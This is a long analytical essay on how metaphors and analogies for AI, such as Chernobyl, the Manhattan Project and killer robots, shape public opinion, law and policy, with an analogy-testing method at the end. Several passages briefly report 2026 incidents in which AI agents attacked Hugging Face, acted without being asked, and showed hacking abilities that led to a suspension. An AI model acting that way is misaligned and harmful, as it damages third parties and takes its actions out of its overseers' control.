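| People rely on machines too much and machines replace them (obsolescence) | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Computers make daily life easier (ease) | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Computers become more powerful than people (uprising) | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Smarter weapons strengthen the armed forces (dominance) | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
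| People prefer AI's company to other people's (alienation) | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Medicine lets people live for ever (immortality) | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| AI becomes the perfect friend (gratification) | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| People become more machine than human (inhumanity) | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

Generally, the more people had heard an idea, the more people thought it likely, with a correlation of about 0.8 across the eight statements. This could be because hearing a story makes people believe it, but it could also be because journalists and novelists prefer to write about things that already seem plausible. Eight statements are also very few for estimating a correlation.

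Concern followed a different pattern. Only a fifth of people had heard that humans might come to prefer AI's company, yet this worried as many people as the far more familiar idea that machines would replace them. The researchers admit that the two statements overlapped by mistake, which may partly explain this result. Evidently, an idea can frighten people the first time they hear it. Nearly three times as many people were concerned as excited about the "perfect friend", which was meant to be a hope.

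Before showing people these statements, Cave and colleagues asked them how they would describe AI to a friend. A quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. Films may still have influenced people who didn't mention them. In the crime experiments, people who couldn't remember the metaphor a few moments later seemed just as likely to be influenced by it as people who could. Viewers may similarly keep a film's picture of AI after forgetting where it came from.

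The survey records what British people thought several years before ChatGPT. It can't show what caused their opinions, because the stories people heard weren't assigned at random.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that talk of human extinction distracts people from harm AI already does, such as treating job applicants unfairly. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they assigned some people to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk and others to read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits.

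The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms, which worried participants much more than extinction did. This is fairly strong evidence because the samples were large and Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

The experiments address only part of the complaint, however. Readers can worry about two things at once, but newspapers have limited space and regulators have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented social and environmental harms.

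The experiments also tested the effect of the danger or benefit a headline emphasised, not the effect of what it compared AI with. So they are better evidence about the 2023 statement on extinction, which named a risk, than about the claim that AI is the new electricity.

### The missing experiment

As of 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that directly compares the effects of nuclear, industrial and fictional comparisons for AI. Such an experiment wouldn't be very hard to run. Researchers could give everyone the same short article about a new AI system and change only the opening sentence, which would liken AI to the atomic bomb for one group, the steam engine for another and Skynet for a third. A control group would read no comparison. Researchers could then ask everyone about the risk and about particular policies, and repeat the questions a month later.

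The sample would have to be large. If about half of the public supports a policy and the researchers want to detect a change of five points, they need 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 altogether:

16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,600

Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that across their three experiments, so the number is within reach.

Separating the comparison from the alarm it causes would be harder. Thibodeau and Boroditsky objected to "Crime is a problem" as a neutral control because replacing "beast" with "problem" also makes the sentence less vivid and less arousing. An atomic bomb is likewise more alarming than a steam engine. If people who read about the bomb wanted stricter laws, they might be reasoning from nuclear history or simply be more frightened. Researchers could check by adding a group that reads a plain but equally alarming statement, such as "AI might kill millions of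 people."

Researchers could also ask people about policies that fit one comparison better than another. Someone who has drawn a lesson from nuclear weapons might favour international inspections in particular, while someone who is only frightened might favour any policy that sounds strict.

### Metaphors that people choose themselves

Researchers can also ask people for their own comparisons, as Myra Cheng and colleagues did when they collected Americans' metaphors for AI over a year. *From tools to thieves* (2025) explains that people often struggle to describe their attitudes to a new technology directly, so a metaphor may reveal attitudes that an ordinary question misses. For example, someone who calls AI a tool may want employers to use it, while someone who calls it a thief may want the law to restrict it.

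Cheng and colleagues also related the metaphors to people's trust in AI, but such a link can't show that the metaphor produced the trust. Suppose an illustrator calls AI a thief after losing her clients to an image generator. The word expresses a distrust that came from losing her clients. If a campaigner persuaded her to say "tool" instead, she would still have the same reason to distrust AI.

Researchers can therefore learn what people think from the metaphors they choose, but can't easily learn why they think it. This also suggests caution about the crime experiments, which assigned metaphors at random, because in ordinary life people often choose metaphors that suit what they already believe.

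### Why polls can't settle it

Opinion polls have the same weakness on a larger scale. They show that many people are worried about AI, but not whether stories or comparisons caused that worry.

In March 2016, more than six years before ChatGPT, 36 per cent of the British public believed that AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). Films, the warnings that Stephen Hawking and others had recently given, or the wording of the question might explain that figure, but modern chatbots can't, because they didn't exist yet.

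Support for regulation has grown since. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reports that 72 per cent of 3,513 UK residents surveyed by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute favoured regulating AI, up from 62 per cent in 2022. It is hard to tell how much stories contributed to this rise, because between the two surveys OpenAI released ChatGPT, employers began to use it, and the heads of AI companies warned about extinction. The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* found that as people used AI more and understood it better, they became more pessimistic about its effect on society. Direct experience, such as seeing a chatbot invent a fact, may be enough to make people uneasy without the influence of films.

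Some invented figures show how hard it would be to find a film's influence in a poll. Suppose a film about AI raises support for regulation by five points among the people who see it, and a tenth of the population does. It would raise national support by half a point:

0.1 × 5 = 0.5

A random survey of 3,513 people has a margin of error of about one and a half points, so the film's influence would be too small to detect. If the comparisons have effects as small as the crime metaphors did, even a story that reached everyone could account for only about half of a ten-point rise.

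By the autumn of 2026, the causes of public opinion about AI were even harder to separate. Americans had recently heard that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, that young people were struggling to find work in jobs exposed to AI, and that a departing Anthropic researcher thought AI could kill everyone. Journalists reported many of these events with references to Oppenheimer or *The Terminator*. A pollster who found that the public had become more afraid could not tell how much of the fear came from the attack and how much from the comparison in the headline.

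Polls are more useful for showing which comparisons match people's existing worries. In a King's College London survey reported in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, two-thirds of the public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. More than half supported a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, to pay for retraining. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* reports that 39 per cent of British adults saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20 per cent as an opportunity. People with these worries may respond more readily to a comparison with the handloom weavers than to one with Skynet, though that too is a guess that needs testing.

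### From opinion to behaviour

There is less evidence about behaviour than about opinions. Researchers usually ask what people think of a policy, because that is much easier than tracking how they vote, what they buy or whether they join a campaign. Even in the crime experiment where people chose which subject to investigate, the investigation was imaginary.

*It's the end of the world and they know it*, a 2018 article by Calvert Jones and Celia Paris, comes closest to answering this question. It reports three experiments on how dystopian fiction affects political attitudes. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action but didn't reduce their trust in the political system. The experiments were about dystopias in general, not AI, and agreeing on a questionnaire that radical action is sometimes justified is very far from carrying out an attack. The results may therefore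 have little bearing on the man who allegedly attacked Altman's house after calling himself a "Butlerian Jihadist".

People who believe AI is dangerous may do nothing about it. In the survey by Cave and colleagues, 62 per cent disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some said they lacked the technical knowledge, while others thought companies would go ahead regardless or that nobody would ask for their opinion. A frightening comparison gives such people another reason to worry but no way to act on it, so a campaigner who wants them to write to a politician may need to explain what the politician could do.

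## Have comparisons changed what governments and courts do?

A comparison can change policy without persuading the public. A president persuaded by one film, or a judge who accepts one analogy, may change policy more than a ten-point shift in a poll would. But politicians also use comparisons to defend decisions they have already made, and it is hard to tell from a speech alone whether the comparison influenced the decision.

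A comparison *caused* a decision if officials would otherwise have decided something else, or decided much later. It *justified* a decision if they had already made up their minds and used the comparison to explain themselves. Dates can help separate the two, because a comparison first made after the decision can't have caused it. The details of the decision can help too. If officials liken AI to aircraft and then write a law that doesn't provide for accident investigators, the comparison probably had little influence on the law.

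In his report for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas, who collected the 55 analogies for AI, also describes five stages at which a metaphor can affect a technology.

| Stage | What a metaphor may influence | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Which ideas engineers pursue and investors fund | Soviet hostility to "thinking machines" |
| Research | Which scholars study a technology's effects, and how | Software code as a kind of law |
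| Agenda | Which problems politicians take up | "Killer robots" |
| Policymaking | Which remedies and agencies seem natural | The internet as "cyberspace" |
| Legislation and judgment | How lawmakers and judges classify the technology | Image generators as "collage tools" |

### Thinking machines and legal code

In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners against American influence attacked cybernetics, the field Norbert Wiener had founded to study control and communication in machines and living things. They called it a "bourgeois pseudoscience", and Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected its comparison of people with machines. Soviet scientists came to see computers as tools to think with, and many worked on managing large, complex systems instead of imitating human thought. Maas adds that the Soviet Academy of Sciences didn't recognise the label "AI" until 1987. By then the American military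 was four years into a ten-year, $1 billion programme to build "machines that think".

The same Soviet campaign also attacked genetics and linguistics, so the hostility to America seems to have come before the objection to the metaphor. The state and the armed forces wanted computers, so the campaign didn't hold back early Soviet machines. The dispute over the metaphor probably affected what researchers tried to do with computers more than whether they could build them. It is hard to say how much the Soviet Union lost, since the American programme didn't produce a thinking machine.

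There is less evidence for the research stage. Some legal scholars liken software code to the text of a law. When a program refuses claims for welfare benefits, they can ask whom it binds, what exceptions it allows and who may change it, without studying how the programmer wrote it. Maas cites an argument that this analogy has helped lawyers study code more productively. That is plausible, but lawyers had good reason to be interested in such programs even without the analogy.

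### Killer robots

In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people, and in 1997 many of them signed a treaty against anti-personnel landmines. In both cases campaigners had described the injuries vividly. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013, has tried to repeat these successes with autonomous weapons, but there is still no treaty.

*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compares the three campaigns. In the 1970s diplomats treated blinding lasers as "future weapons", which seemed less urgent than napalm. Supporters of a ban later concentrated on blindness, which everyone could imagine even though the weapon was unfamiliar. They explained that a laser could make an eyeball explode, that the blindness would be permanent, and that no prosthesis could help.

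Autonomous weapons don't cause a distinctive injury, since a missile does the same damage whether an officer or a computer chose the target. Campaigners object to the missing human decision, which is hard to show in a photograph. The phrase "killer robots" is vivid, but it makes people think of a metal soldier. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a weapon is autonomous because of what it does, and that it may look nothing like a robot.

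The campaign also borrowed the landmine campaign's argument that the weapon can't tell a soldier from a child. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, point out that this argument would make autonomous weapons acceptable as soon as they could tell the difference. They would put more weight on human dignity, and they recommend a rule that requires human control instead of a ban on a whole class of weapons.

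But better language might not have been enough. Armies saw little use for blinding lasers, while many want autonomous weapons. The campaign against killer robots has also stayed with talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Landmine campaigners left that forum after a single failed conference in 1996, according to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, and got their treaty through separate negotiations whose rules allowed a two-thirds majority to settle disagreements.

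In October 2026, 163 of the UN's 193 members backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. But under the consensus rule, one country can block a treaty. In November the convention's members gave a group of government experts two more years to work on an instrument. The experts are to recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. The United States and Russia reportedly opposed starting negotiations on binding rules immediately.

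A more frightening name for the weapons wouldn't change the voting rule, but the campaign did help set the agenda. Rosert and Sauer report that governments agree almost unanimously that campaigners made autonomous weapons a subject for UN arms control. The older campaigns have also influenced what the experts are discussing, since one option is a binding protocol to the same convention, the form the ban on blinding lasers took.

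### Cyberspace and product safety

The science-fiction writer William Gibson coined the word "cyberspace" in 1982. The American military later adopted the word and treated the internet as a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. Maas argues that this expanded the military's role in computer security and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. If the internet is a territory, defending it sounds like the military's job. He quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof on what other names imply. An "information superhighway" sounds like infrastructure that the government pays for and regulates, while a "World Wide Web" sounds like something that grew by itself and perhaps can't be regulated.

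The Pentagon also had more practical reasons. In 2008 malicious software got into its classified networks, and the following year the Pentagon ordered that Cyber Command be created. It would have needed someone to defend those networks whatever it called the internet. The metaphor may have done more to extend the military's role beyond its own computers.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, builds a comparison into law by drawing on product safety rules. A company that sells a lift in the EU must show that the lift meets safety requirements, keep technical documents, attach a CE mark and watch for faults after the sale. The Act sets out similar steps for "high-risk" AI systems, including some that screen job applicants. These provisions do follow from the comparison. But the EU already had decades of product law and strong powers to regulate goods sold across its market, which may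 explain the choice better than a belief that AI resembles products such as lifts.

Unlike a lift, a language model has many uses, from writing poems to screening job applicants. The European Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. Legislators later added separate rules for general-purpose models. The makers of the most powerful ones must assess risks from development as well as use, which partly answers the objection that product-safety law does not cover what happens before a product goes on sale.

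### Collage tools in court

In January 2023 three artists sued the companies behind several image generators, including Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion. The artists called the generators "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of other people's pictures and combine them. Critics of the lawsuit instead compared a generator to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The difference matters because storing copies of pictures might well infringe copyright, while keeping only measurements of them probably doesn't.

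Some rough arithmetic counts against the collage comparison. An early version of Stable Diffusion took up about 4 billion bytes, and its makers had trained it on about 2 billion pictures:

4,000,000,000 bytes / 2,000,000,000 pictures = 2 bytes per picture

Even a small digital photograph takes up many thousands of bytes, so the model can't hold a usable copy of every training picture. It could still hold copies of a few, and researchers have made it reproduce some almost exactly.

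The American judge in the artists' case, William Orrick, dismissed most of their claims in October 2023 and told them to clarify what they meant by compressed copies. In August 2024 he allowed the copyright claims in their revised complaint to proceed. In effect he turned the metaphor into a question about what the model contains. Two European courts answered similar questions in November 2025. The High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", because it didn't store the pictures. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, which ChatGPT had repeated almost word for word. The courts applied different laws to different systems, so both rulings could be right.

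Two American rulings, made two days apart in June 2025, show that an analogy may matter little to the result. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books, though it could not build a permanent library from pirated copies. He likened the authors' complaint to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison in a case against Meta, because teaching a child to write doesn't create a product that can turn out countless competing works. But he still ruled for Meta, because the authors suing it had produced too little evidence of harm to their sales. The analogy could matter more in a later case if authors bring better evidence.

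An analogy is more likely to decide a case when an existing law treats two familiar things differently. Section 230, which shields American websites from liability for users' posts, is an example. The Regulatory Review explains that a court that likens a chatbot to a search engine might extend this protection to the chatbot's maker. If the court instead regards the chatbot as creating its own answers, the maker may be liable for answers that break the law.

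### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. That day, Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in the Associated Press article *Biden signing new AI order* that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with him, told the reporters that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

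Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. The A.V. Club went further with the headline *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*. Reed had said neither, and his remark implies that Biden was worried before he saw the film.

Boak and O'Brien describe many other influences on Biden. His science advisers discussed AI at two meetings, and so did his Cabinet. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. He thought the government had acted too late on social media. Labour and civil rights groups were pressing him about harms AI was already causing. In June, before the film opened in July, he told campaigners in San Francisco to take as long as they needed to explain their concerns.

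The order's contents fit these causes better than they fit the film. Biden gave priority to labelling AI-generated material because of the fake images and voices. The requirement that leading developers share their safety tests with the government has more to do with the Entity, but the order built on promises that companies had already made. Without the film, the order would probably have been much the same.

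### Reagan and *WarGames*

There is much better evidence that *WarGames* influenced President Reagan. *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) uses interviews and documents from the Reagan Library to reconstruct what happened. Reagan watched the film on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about nuclear arms talks, he described the plot in detail to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on computer security.

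Unlike the Biden story, this account includes a specific question from the president, a reply and the official studies that followed. CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) is consistent with it. The document contains an early draft and a covering note dated 7 September. A working group had first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. According to the note, the draft now covered computers as well, a significant change in scope. The note doesn't mention the film, so a routine revision could also explain the timing.

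Other people had been worried for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network. A House Judiciary subcommittee discussed a computer-crime bill in September 1982, nine months before *WarGames* opened (*Federal Computer Systems Protection Act*, 1984). Ware had also advised the film's writers. They wondered whether a teenager could plausibly dial into a military computer, and he told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. The film therefore brought Reagan a warning that Ware had given sixteen years earlier.

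It doesn't explain what the directive said. The signed text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), is mainly about foreign spying and doesn't mention teenage hackers. It gave the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in protecting government systems, and the NSA had prepared the draft that the working group discussed. Donald Latham, the directive's main author and a former NSA analyst, knew that the agency had been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications and that those countries might do the same to the United States.

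Congress disliked this arrangement because the NSA was not supposed to spy on Americans, and later passed a law overriding the directive. So the film probably caused Reagan's question and sped up the official response, but it did not determine the remedy.

*WarGames* had a less certain influence on criminal law. Now I Know's *How Matthew Broderick Helped Shape American Computer Law* reports that a 1983 congressional hearing opened with a clip of the hero breaking into his school's computer to change a grade. Congress passed a computer-crime law in 1984 and expanded it in 1986. But it had been considering such a law before the film came out, and BRG's *Nervous System* traces the 1983 hearings to a real group of young hackers, the 414s. The clip may have helped explain the problem to members of Congress more than it convinced them that one existed.

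### From speech to legal text

The comparison with the Manhattan Project now appears in an official document as well as in speeches. In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research, and the order likens the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It puts the Department of Energy in charge of linking government supercomputers and scientific data. The department's laboratories partly grew out of the wartime project, but they also own many of the computers, which is enough reason to choose the department. An executive order also can't provide money on the wartime scale without Congress. The comparison seems to justify the programme's importance more than it explains any of the order's provisions.

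The tobacco industry is a more useful precedent for the Californian AI safety law that Anthropic supported. In June 2025, three months before the law passed, an expert report for the governor examined how tobacco companies hid what they knew about the dangers of smoking, and recommended more openness from AI developers. The law fits the lesson from tobacco well, because it requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise the alarm.

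However, the governor had vetoed a bill with similar provisions in 2024, and the new bill already included the protection for employees before the report came out. Most of these ideas therefore can't have come from the tobacco comparison. The comparison may still have helped persuade the governor to sign. But the new bill was also milder, since it dropped a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely, and that may explain his change of mind better than the comparison does.

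## How can a reader test a comparison?

Readers can test a comparison with a method that two Harvard professors, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, designed for officials with little time. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) is about how American presidents and their advisers have used and misused history. *The Field Grade Leader's Thinking in Time*, a summary for military planners, quotes their warning about the "seductive influence of an analogy".

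### Neustadt and May's method

Before thinking about the past, an official using the method writes down what is known about the present situation, what is unclear, and what people are presuming. The official then compares "now" with "then" by listing likenesses and differences.

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, President Truman thought of Japan in Manchuria, Italy in Ethiopia and Hitler in Austria. In the 1930s each aggressor had got away with it and wanted more. According to The New York Review of Books, Neustadt and May support Truman's first decision to send troops but think he drew false analogies. The 1930s gave him a reason to resist the invasion but no way to decide where to stop, and that autumn his forces pushed on through North Korea until China entered the war.

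Testing a comparison can also show that part of it holds. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers argued about whether bombing the Soviet missile sites without warning would be another Pearl Harbor. Obsidian Rook's *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* (2015), a reader's guide to the book, recounts that the argument brought out the differences, but that the advisers hesitated because the bombing would still have been a surprise attack.

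May had his students write the comparison at the top of a page, draw a line down the middle, and list at least three similarities on one side and three differences on the other. In Quartz's *Could World War III be coming?*, his colleague Graham Allison did this for the Europe of 1914 and the America and China of 2014, with seven points in each column. Counting the points would not have been enough, because the columns were equal and some of the differences made war look more likely. For example, many of Europe's monarchs in 1914 were related, while American and Chinese leaders have much less in common. Allison concluded that war was more likely than he had thought, but still unlikely.

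Some comparisons are hard to spot because people state them as rules. President Carter's team believed that a new president can get almost anything done in his first hundred days. Neustadt and May argue that this belief was an analogy with earlier presidents whose popularity, unlike Carter's, had helped to elect a friendly Congress. "Governments never regulate until people die" may also be a comparison stated as a rule.

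Neustadt and May's evidence is a set of case histories, which they chose knowing how each one ended. These cases don't show that officials who fill in the lists make better decisions, and Neustadt and May say the lists can't replace judgment. But the lists take little effort to fill in, and a careless analogy can be persuasive. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) cites a study in which appeals to history changed support for a foreign policy by about 7 per cent.

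### Khong on Vietnam

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examines how President Johnson's government decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. He argues that officials used historical analogies to define the problem, judge the stakes and estimate whether a policy would work, as well as to defend their decisions. Some historians think politicians quote history only to defend what they have already decided.

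*Afghanistanization* (Hornstein, 2021) quotes Khong's finding that policymakers pick analogies "on the basis of superficial similarities". Vietnam looked like Korea because both were Asian countries divided into a communist north and a non-communist south, and American troops had saved the south in Korea. George Ball, a senior official at the State Department, pointed out in 1964 that South Korea, unlike South Vietnam, had had a stable government, the support of the United Nations, and an enemy who came openly across the border. His colleagues mostly kept the analogy anyway. Khong explains this partly by people's tendency to fit new information into the picture they already have.

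Saying that something is "like Korea" tells a reader very little, because the Korean War has no fixed lesson. In the Rockefeller Foundation essay on AI metaphors, it stands for a quagmire to avoid, while Munich stands for the need to fight. In Khong's account, Korea encouraged Johnson to intervene in Vietnam, but to do so gradually, because he feared bringing China in again.

### Five questions

Khong's findings suggest that a list of likenesses isn't enough, because someone who is attached to an analogy can always find more of them. Five questions make it harder to cheat:

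1. What exactly does the comparison claim?
2. What caused the outcome in the source?
3. Is that cause present in the target?
4. Which other comparison predicts something different?
5. What observation would count against the claim?

The second and third questions focus on causes because people are easily drawn to surface features, as Dedre Gentner's work on analogy shows. Similarly, an E-IR article on rivalry between America and China recommends looking more at the mechanisms that drove events, such as entangling alliances, than at which country resembles Germany. It also suggests trying the Cold War analogy with America in the role of the Soviet Union, which is an easy way to find out how much of an analogy's appeal depends on which country is given which role.

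The fifth question came up in 1976, after soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught swine flu. American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and prepared to vaccinate the whole country. A public health expert named Alexander asked what information would change the group's mind, and whether it would matter if every case was mild or if nobody outside the base fell ill. Neustadt and May report that he "never got an answer". No pandemic came, and the government stopped the vaccinations after some people developed a rare paralysing illness.

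### An AI Chernobyl

One comparison that needs this test is the prediction that governments will regulate AI only after it has had its own Chernobyl. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that the head of an AI company had told him privately that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Russell tells the story again in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, and Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* repeats it from a podcast interview with him. The three accounts count as one source, because they all rest on Russell's report of what one executive, whom he hasn't named, told him.

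Russell doesn't want anyone to wait for a Chernobyl-like disaster before acting on AI safety. In Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*, he warned that after such a disaster people would say "shut it down" and the trillions of dollars invested in AI would be wasted.

Taken literally, the claim is already false. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and California passed its safety law in 2025, and neither law followed a catastrophe. A fairer version is that the American federal government won't make binding rules for the most powerful systems until one of them causes a disaster, and will make them then. This version combines two claims, that a disaster is necessary for regulation and that it is enough, and either could be true without the other.

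"Disaster" needs a definition too. In his conversation with Gilman, Russell's examples were an engineered pathogen and a cyberattack that cuts off a whole country's electricity or paralyses its banks for weeks. He put the death toll at about 4,000 for Chernobyl and 20 million for COVID. The Chernobyl figure is an estimate of eventual deaths, as only about 30 people died in the first few months. A prediction that would fit anything from 30 deaths to 20 million is hard to test, so here a disaster means an event that causes at least 1,000 deaths.

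Neustadt and May's three lists then look something like this:

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and nobody died | Whether AI could soon kill 1,000 people | People would know that AI was to blame |
| Europe and California have passed AI laws | What powers Washington would want | A frightened government regulates, instead of banning AI or racing to control it |
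| Russell has reported an executive's prediction | Who the executive is, and what he bases it on | Someone who understands AI also understands governments |

### What the reactor accidents changed

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel made it look as though the valve had closed, so the operators reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation got out, and scientists have not clearly linked any deaths to it.

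The reaction was much bigger than the physical harm. Bhardwaj reports in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that public support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979. The accident probably caused much of this drop, but the polls were two years apart, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident. Federal regulators imposed stricter rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans. In December the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has experts from each company inspect the others' plants.

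A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test in April 1986. Soviet engineers modified other reactors of the same design. Within five months governments agreed on treaties to warn and help each other after nuclear accidents, and the industry later set up a worldwide version of America's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Italy closed its nuclear plants after a 1987 vote against nuclear power, while neighbouring France kept its plants running, so a disaster alone doesn't determine what a government will do.

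Governments already supervised nuclear reactors before the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so neither accident supports the idea that regulation comes only after a disaster. The United States had licensed civilian reactors since the 1950s, and its Nuclear Regulatory Commission was four years old at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. The Soviet state both owned and supervised the Chernobyl reactor. Both accidents led people to tighten existing rules. The United States has no AI regulator whose rules it could tighten in that way.

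### Whether the causes are present

*There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an opinion piece by a member of the institute's advisory board, explains why the power companies cooperated. They realised that one company's bad performance would destroy public confidence in all of them. The industry could also supply the best experts. And in self-regulating industries, companies fear that the government will impose something more burdensome if they don't regulate themselves.

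The author thinks the last of these may be AI's biggest problem, because the government seems to have lost its ability to intervene credibly. AI companies may also refuse to lend key engineers to inspect competitors, or to let competitors' engineers in. He still recommends that the companies build an oversight body themselves, and thinks Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal to embed outside evaluators in AI companies would serve a similar function. But the institute mainly helps companies learn about risks and doesn't forbid them to build reactors, whereas the executive in Russell's story wants a government to stop a race.

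A disaster also has to be recognisable. Soviet officials said nothing about Chernobyl until a Swedish power station picked up its radiation two days later. If a power grid failed, engineers might need months to find out whether an AI agent, a foreign government or a software update caused it, and a company with something to lose could dispute their findings.

Other comparisons lead to different predictions. The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 accepted restrictions without having had an accident, which suggests that restrictions don't require a disaster. American lawmakers complained about the harms of social media for years but passed few federal rules, so harm may not be enough. A supporter of the Chernobyl comparison could answer that the biologists had little money at stake, and that social media never killed a thousand people in a day. Both answers are reasonable, but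 they narrow the prediction to rich industries and sudden deaths.

### The summer of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 look more like Three Mile Island than Chernobyl, because they caused alarm but few physical injuries. Officials did little about them at first. On 12 September, VandeHei wrote in *It's not too late* (2026) that the White House, Congress and the leading companies had made no serious effort to control AI. Two weeks later, Parekh found in *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (2026) that governments were mostly "debating, drafting and waiting", while OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for.

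This fits the claim that nothing happens without a disaster, but it hardly tests it. Suppose that someone is undecided between that claim and a rival view, on which Congress has a one in ten chance of passing a strong AI law in any year. If a year goes by with no disaster and no law, the chance that the claim is right rises only from 50 to about 53 per cent:

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

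One event counts against the claim. Gilman reports that, although nobody had died, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after its release because it had shown alarming hacking abilities in tests. Russell also told him that the White House had quietly begun to discuss with AI companies a system like the one for approving medicines, which would have been unthinkable six months earlier. But the government lifted its restrictions a couple of weeks later, and the model went back on sale.

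A supporter of the Chernobyl claim can say that a suspension of a few weeks isn't regulation. That may be right, but a supporter could dismiss any inconvenient event this way, so the objection would be more convincing if the supporter had defined regulation beforehand. For future cases, regulation could be defined as a law that lets a federal agency block the release of a dangerous model. If Congress passes such a law before AI has killed 1,000 people, a disaster wasn't necessary. If AI kills 1,000 people and Congress still hasn't passed such a law two years later, a disaster wasn't enough.

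A reader can test the comparison with Three Mile Island sooner. The power companies founded their institute about nine months after the accident. If the attack on Hugging Face was AI's equivalent, all the large AI companies should belong to a joint inspection body by about April 2027.

Neustadt and May would also ask for betting odds. Someone who says that regulation will come "only" after a disaster, but would bet no more than three to one on it, thinks the chance is 75 per cent, so it would be more honest to say "probably".

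### One comparison or several

Neustadt and May thought that officials do better with several analogies than with one overused favourite, according to The Strategist. Fujimoto and Benz deliberately use only one, nuclear arms control, in their paper on military AI. They give three reasons: the dangers are on a comparable scale, the Cold War offers the longest record of hostile superpowers making agreements they could verify, and AI researchers already have some intuition about nuclear deterrence. They add that more analogies would fragment a short paper.

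The second reason is the best, since Fujimoto and Benz are writing about treaties between hostile superpowers. The third is familiarity, which is a good reason to use the analogy in a lecture but also led Johnson's advisers to the Korea comparison. The choice still has some merit, because a critic can check one detailed comparison much more easily than five mentioned in passing, and Fujimoto and Benz do list ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons.

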